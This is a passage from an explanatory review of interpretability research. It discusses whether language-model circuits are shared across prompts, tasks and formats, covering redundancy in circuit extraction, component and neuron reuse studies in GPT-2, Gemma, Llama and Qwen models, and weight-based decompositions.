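Redundancy is a plausible reason why one computation can yield several circuits. Suppose two connections, p and q, carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. A search method removes whichever connection seems to matter least. On frequent tokens, removing p costs 0.2 points of accuracy and removing q costs 0.3, so the method deletes p. Now q is indispensable and stays. On rare tokens the costs happen to be 0.3 and 0.2, so the method deletes q and keeps p. The two circuits have no connection in common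 at this point, although the model did exactly the same thing on both kinds of token. (The numbers are invented, but the search method in the study does prune step by step in this way.)

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reaches a related conclusion about circuit extraction in general. As Rai and colleagues summarise it, several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. If two different circuits are both faithful to the task, their faithfulness doesn't show whether the model runs both on every prompt or normally relies mostly on one, with the other as a backup. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy models exhaustively and also found that several different circuits could meet the usual criteria at once.

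### Why divergence is weak evidence

Neither a shared node nor a difference between two graphs is enough to establish whether they reflect one mechanism or two. Rai and colleagues measured a baseline for such differences by extracting two circuits from separate halves of the same set of prompts. The overlap was only 0.58, compared with about 0.03 for random selections of the same size. An overlap of 0.5 between circuits for two kinds of prompt may therefore look like a large difference but be close to what a second extraction from the same kind would give.

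Overlap was also a poor guide to whether circuits are interchangeable. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs whose circuits both worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs where only one did, and 0.45 for the seven pairs where neither did. A very low overlap is a reason to look for separate mechanisms, but the graphs don't show whether two circuits are fully or only partly interchangeable.

The parts that stay the same across extractions are better candidates for the mechanism than the parts that vary. Keeping only the connections that appear in most runs is a practical way to find them. This is harder across models, where researchers have to look for the same roles instead of the same components, because head 9.9 in one model has no particular relation to head 9.9 in another. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Tigges and colleagues found consistent circuits for the recipient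 task across Pythia models of different sizes. That suggests the roles are stable, but the signals between them can still vary, as with head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The stable parts may also include general machinery that the model needs for any sentence, so they need to be tested with the same control outputs as a meeting point in an attribution graph.

None of this shows that the two name orders in GPT-2 small use the same computation. The token-frequency tests could have missed a very small advantage on a circuit's own band. They had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. They also compared connections between whole components without separating positions or features, so a difference like the one at head 9.9 could exist undetected inside a connection. There is also little reason for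 a model to copy rare words differently from common ones, whereas changing the order of names makes some shortcuts available and others useless.

### Which parts to exchange

Swapping whole circuits between prompts is a good start, but a circuit can pass because it contains both mechanisms. A more precise test would start with the connections shared by the circuits for both name orders. The researcher would add only the connections specific to recipient-first prompts and score the result on recipient-second prompts, then compare that score with the one from adding the recipient-second connections instead. If the two sets are alternative ways of carrying the same information, both should help about equally. If they belong to different mechanisms, the recipient-second connections should help much more. Adding equally many random connections would show how much any addition helps.

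For a still more direct test, the researcher runs the model on two sentences that introduce the same names in opposite orders, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer to both is "Mary". The researcher then swaps only the signals that head 9.9 receives at "to" between the two runs and checks where the head attends.

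If the signals identify the recipient without reference to the order, exchanging them should change nothing, as happened when researchers exchanged activations between rare and common tokens. If one direction records whether the recipient came first or second, the exchange should make the head attend to "John" in both sentences. If the model uses a "second item" signal for one order and more general cues for the other, putting the "second item" signal into the recipient-first sentence might draw the head to "John". Putting the general cues into the recipient-second sentence should weaken its attention to "Mary" without reliably moving it to "John".

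An exchange between two sentences with the same order but different wordings should have little effect, so it can serve as a control. The final logits alone could be misleading, because the backup name movers may restore "Mary" after the exchange. The attention of head 9.9 doesn't have this problem, because heads in the same or later layers can't influence it.

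## Different tasks: ablating one task's circuit and measuring another

A model may use some of the same parts for tasks as different as adding numbers and answering science questions. The obvious test is to remove the circuit for one task and measure performance on the other. The result depends heavily on what counts as a part.

### Early evidence for reuse

The 2022 circuit for finding who received the drink explained how one small model handles one kind of sentence. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model uses that circuit for anything else. They found a similar circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt in that task describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of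 the pencil. Both tasks require choosing one of several words in the prompt and copying it.

Each circuit consisted of the 2% of attention heads that mattered most for its task. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Some of these shared heads detect the word that occurs twice ("John" or "pencil"), and others copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in how they use the repetition. In the recipient task, inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads gather information about the repeated object and direct the copying heads towards its colour.

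GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the recipient circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the recipient circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than the 78%, because the researchers used what they knew about one task to correctly predict the effect of an intervention on another. The experiment shows that the copying heads can respond to inhibition in the colour task, but it doesn't show that they normally rely on it.

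Lan and Barez (2023), in *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, compared three more similar tasks, which were continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads were important for all three tasks. Lan and Barez also kept one circuit at a time and replaced the activations of all other components with activations from scrambled sequences. They then measured the difference in logits between the correct next item and the last item in the prompt, as a share of that difference in the intact model.

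| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Recipient of the drink | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The circuit for number words works on all three tasks, while the circuit for numerals works poorly on number words. This fits the finding that the number-word circuit contains almost all of the numerals circuit. The recipient circuit serves as a control. With only that circuit left, the model favoured repeating the last item, so not every circuit can continue a sequence.

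However, this control tests only sufficiency. We would have to remove the recipient circuit to find out whether the sequence tasks need any part of it. Li and Subramani make a related objection to both studies, which is that a shared part may belong to a shared algorithm or may be something the model needs for every task.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the recipient task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and the challenging questions from ARC, a collection of school science exams. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

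For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and took the top 10% as the example's circuit. A unit was either a component or a single neuron in an MLP block. The task's circuit, S, contained every unit that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. To measure consistency, they calculated

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

where C_i is the circuit for example i and the vertical bars count units. If an example's circuit has 70 components and 60 of them are in S, its reuse is 86%.

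They then set the outputs of the units in S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. To control for general damage, they also removed a random set of units from outside S. This capacity-conserved control was meant to have as many units as S and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The difference gives

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

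A circuit can pass this test and still be equally necessary for other tasks. The specificity gap measures whether it is. For task A,

gap_A = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right. Without a random set of components it gets 60%, and without the addition circuit it gets 15%. The necessity is 45 / 90, or 0.5, which looks like good evidence that the model uses this circuit to add. But if removing each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers accuracy on sums by an average of 73 points, the specificity gap is only 75 − 73 = 2 points. The circuit for science questions would then be about as important for addition as the addition circuit itself. (These numbers are invented.)

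Li and Subramani scored units in two ways. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses the common estimate, change in activation times sensitivity, but averages the sensitivity over several points between a prompt and an altered prompt with a different answer. Relevance patching (RelP) calculates the sensitivity under simplified rules, such as holding the attention patterns fixed.

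| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The same components recur across examples of a task, but removing them hurts other tasks about as much as that task. Few of a task's neurons recur across its examples, but removing them hurts the task far more than removing another task's neurons does. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

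### Why the unit changes the answer

Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks with 9,216 neurons each. Suppose addition depends on 100 neurons in one block and Boolean logic on 100 others in the same block. If we compare the circuits by component, the block is shared, and removing it would impair both tasks, but if we compare them by neuron, there is no overlap. Both results would be correct because they describe the circuits at different levels of detail.

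MLP blocks explain much of the component result. They are a small minority of components, but with EAP-IG, the addition circuit for an average example in Gemma 2 2B contains about 24 of the 26 blocks. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks is unlikely to perform any task well, so a specificity gap near zero is almost guaranteed. RelP selects fewer blocks in the Gemma models and gives gaps of 13 to 14 points. But in the Llama and Qwen models, the gap with RelP is still close to zero, so the large number of blocks can't fully explain the result.

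In Llama-3.2-3B, the average addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a random control set with the same mix of MLP blocks and attention heads. The high necessity of such a circuit may therefore partly reflect the greater importance of MLP blocks. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares the circuits of different tasks instead of using the random control.

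For the same reason, these results don't directly refute the earlier case for reuse. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, and they note that a previously identified circuit for choosing a later year shared essentially no heads with the recipient circuit. Overlap among heads therefore isn't inevitable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, only three of which are heads. A fair check of the 78% figure would measure the specificity gap using heads alone.

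The three shared heads also show that reuse can mean different things. One attends mainly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which reveals little about any task. Another puts 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the recipient task. This head may perform a general operation, finding the words that matter in any prompt. Li and Subramani accept that such reuse could help models generalise and is worth studying for its own sake.

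Some components seem specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks. For this test, a component counted as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in the circuit for every example of that task. Addition was the only task with such a clear result. For the others, removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

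The neuron results are harder to interpret because the circuits vary so much in size. In Gemma 2 2B with EAP-IG, the circuit for challenging science questions has fewer than 200 neurons, while the one for questions about colours has nearly 7,000. Removing another task's circuit can therefore mean removing many more or many fewer neurons than the task's own circuit has. This might inflate the gap for the colour questions, but it can't explain the result for the science questions. Removing their small circuit hurt performance on them more than removing the other circuits did on average, even though most of those were larger.

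Reuse among neurons can also be low when the model solves different examples in the same way. In Haiku, the lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 matters for 200 of the 10,000 sums. The model would use a neuron with the same role for all 200 sums, but that neuron would appear in only about 2% of the example circuits, far below the 50% needed to be included in the task's circuit. The reuse score therefore can't distinguish unrelated mechanisms from one mechanism that uses different entries of the same lookup table.

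### Two methods, two circuits

A circuit also depends on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani found that, for the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap (components in both divided by components in either) of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. On average, switching from EAP-IG to RelP therefore changed a circuit's components more than switching tasks did.

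One reason is that the methods tend to select different kinds of component. EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and more components from early layers, at least when the circuit is limited to 10% of components. Two circuits that consist mostly of MLP blocks have a high overlap whatever their tasks are. When the circuits were made of neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an even lower overlap, 0.16.

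This makes it risky to compare circuits from different studies. If one group traces addition with EAP-IG and another traces Boolean logic with RelP, a low overlap may come from the methods alone. Even when both circuits come from the same method, a high overlap needs to be compared with a baseline from unrelated tasks. The effects of removing the circuits are more informative, and the main pattern there is the same across methods. Components are consistent but mostly unspecific, while neurons are specific but inconsistent.

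### Features are much like neurons

Features might combine the advantages of both, since researchers train them to represent recognisable kinds of input. Li and Subramani tried features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 for each layer. They call the result preliminary because it covers one model.

The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits. Their average gap was 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and roughly zero for components. They were also about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons. But they were only slightly more consistent. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%.

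The recipient task shows why a feature can recur across many examples without being important to the output. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead removed each example's own top 10% of features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

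If that is right, a circuit built from what most examples share may leave out the step that produces the answer. Reuse could also be low because some features represent particular names, and the examples might all follow the same procedure with different names. Testing this would require grouping features by role, so that a feature for "Mary" in one prompt is matched with one for "Kelly" in another. But as with supernodes, the grouping itself can create the appearance of sharing.

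### One skill in several formats

Changing a problem's format is a bigger change than rewording the prompt but a smaller one than changing the task. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They defined each format's circuit as the top 1% of MLP neurons for that format. Because the models often got the problems in words wrong, they traced the models' actual answers rather than the correct ones.

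| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 between circuits of equal size means that about a quarter of the neurons in each are also in the other. That is far more than the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of this size, but it is still small for what a person would call the same sum.

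The overlap predicts performance. Models whose English circuit was more like their circuit for digits were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian result was not statistically significant. Within a single model, the problems written in words that it solved also tended to draw more on the neurons for digits. The answer was almost always wrong when those neurons contributed little, and more likely to be right, though far from certain, when they contributed a lot.

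The average overlap for a format can hide differences between its problems. A model may use the circuit for digits on one English sum and not on the next. de Varda and colleagues also patched the neurons and confirmed that their causal role, as well as their estimated contribution, predicts whether the model solves a problem. Some problems may still be easier for several reasons at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit added information beyond measures of the model's confidence, but in Spanish and Italian the model's uncertainty about the next token was the better predictor. The researchers also acknowledge that finding shared neurons doesn't establish which procedure they carry out.

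In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested a larger change of format. They used symbolic prompts containing different numbers of the letters B and C, and measured how the balance affected the model's preference for "yes" over "no", neither of which was a correct answer. In the small model Pythia-410M, they selected eight attention heads that strongly influenced this effect. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, saying for example that an item "is open" or "is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other.

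The model answered 77.2% of these questions correctly. Removing the eight symbolic heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for removing random heads from the same layers. Removing eight heads selected on the reports lowered it by 15.2 points. The symbolic heads therefore matter for ordinary sentences too, but only about half as much as the heads selected on the reports.

The heads might weigh the evidence in both formats, or they might only help write "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish these explanations, but there is some evidence for the second. When they selected heads for symbolic prompts with other pairs of answers, the set for "various" and "successful" had an overlap of 0.61 with the set for "yes" and "no", but only 0.24 with the set for "cat" and "dog". If the heads only weighed the evidence, the answer words should have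 made less difference. To test this, one could select heads on symbolic prompts with "cat" and "dog" as the answers, then remove them while the model answers "yes" or "no" about the reports. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the formats share more than the answer words.

### Dividing up the weights

All these units divide up the model's architecture or its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights instead. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

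W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_c^T

Each piece, called a parameter subcomponent, reads one direction, V_c, and writes another, U_c. The researchers trained the pieces so that the model needs as few of them as possible at any token and keeps working when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. This is stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once, which could hide the effects of two pieces that cancel each other out.

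They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of the 9,972 pieces in use, the model needed an average of 205 at each token, or about 2%. A few were needed on nearly every token, including two in layer 1 that mattered on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Together, these two make attention heads attend to the previous token and others just before it. Both extend across several heads, and removing their interaction destroyed this attention in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. Comparing heads would count several shared parts, although the model seems to have one mechanism spread across them.

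The number of pieces in use also depends less on the researcher's choices than the number of features does. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available, because broad features split into narrower ones. Overlap measured in pieces should therefore depend less on how many the researcher makes available than overlap measured in features.

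The pieces are still an imperfect description of the model. With only the pieces judged important, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The method also held up only against short searches for damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, but above 25 after 160. Because the method relies on different pieces being needed at different times, it may not work well for separating two mechanisms that are both active on almost every token.

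Better units can correct mistakes such as counting one mechanism as several heads or treating an MLP block as a single part. They don't show whether two tasks share a circuit, because even a perfect list of units would include some that every task needs. In this small model, the pair that attends to recent tokens would probably appear in the circuits for almost any two tasks, as MLP blocks do in the larger models. Researchers would still have to remove the pair and compare the damage across related and unrelated tasks.
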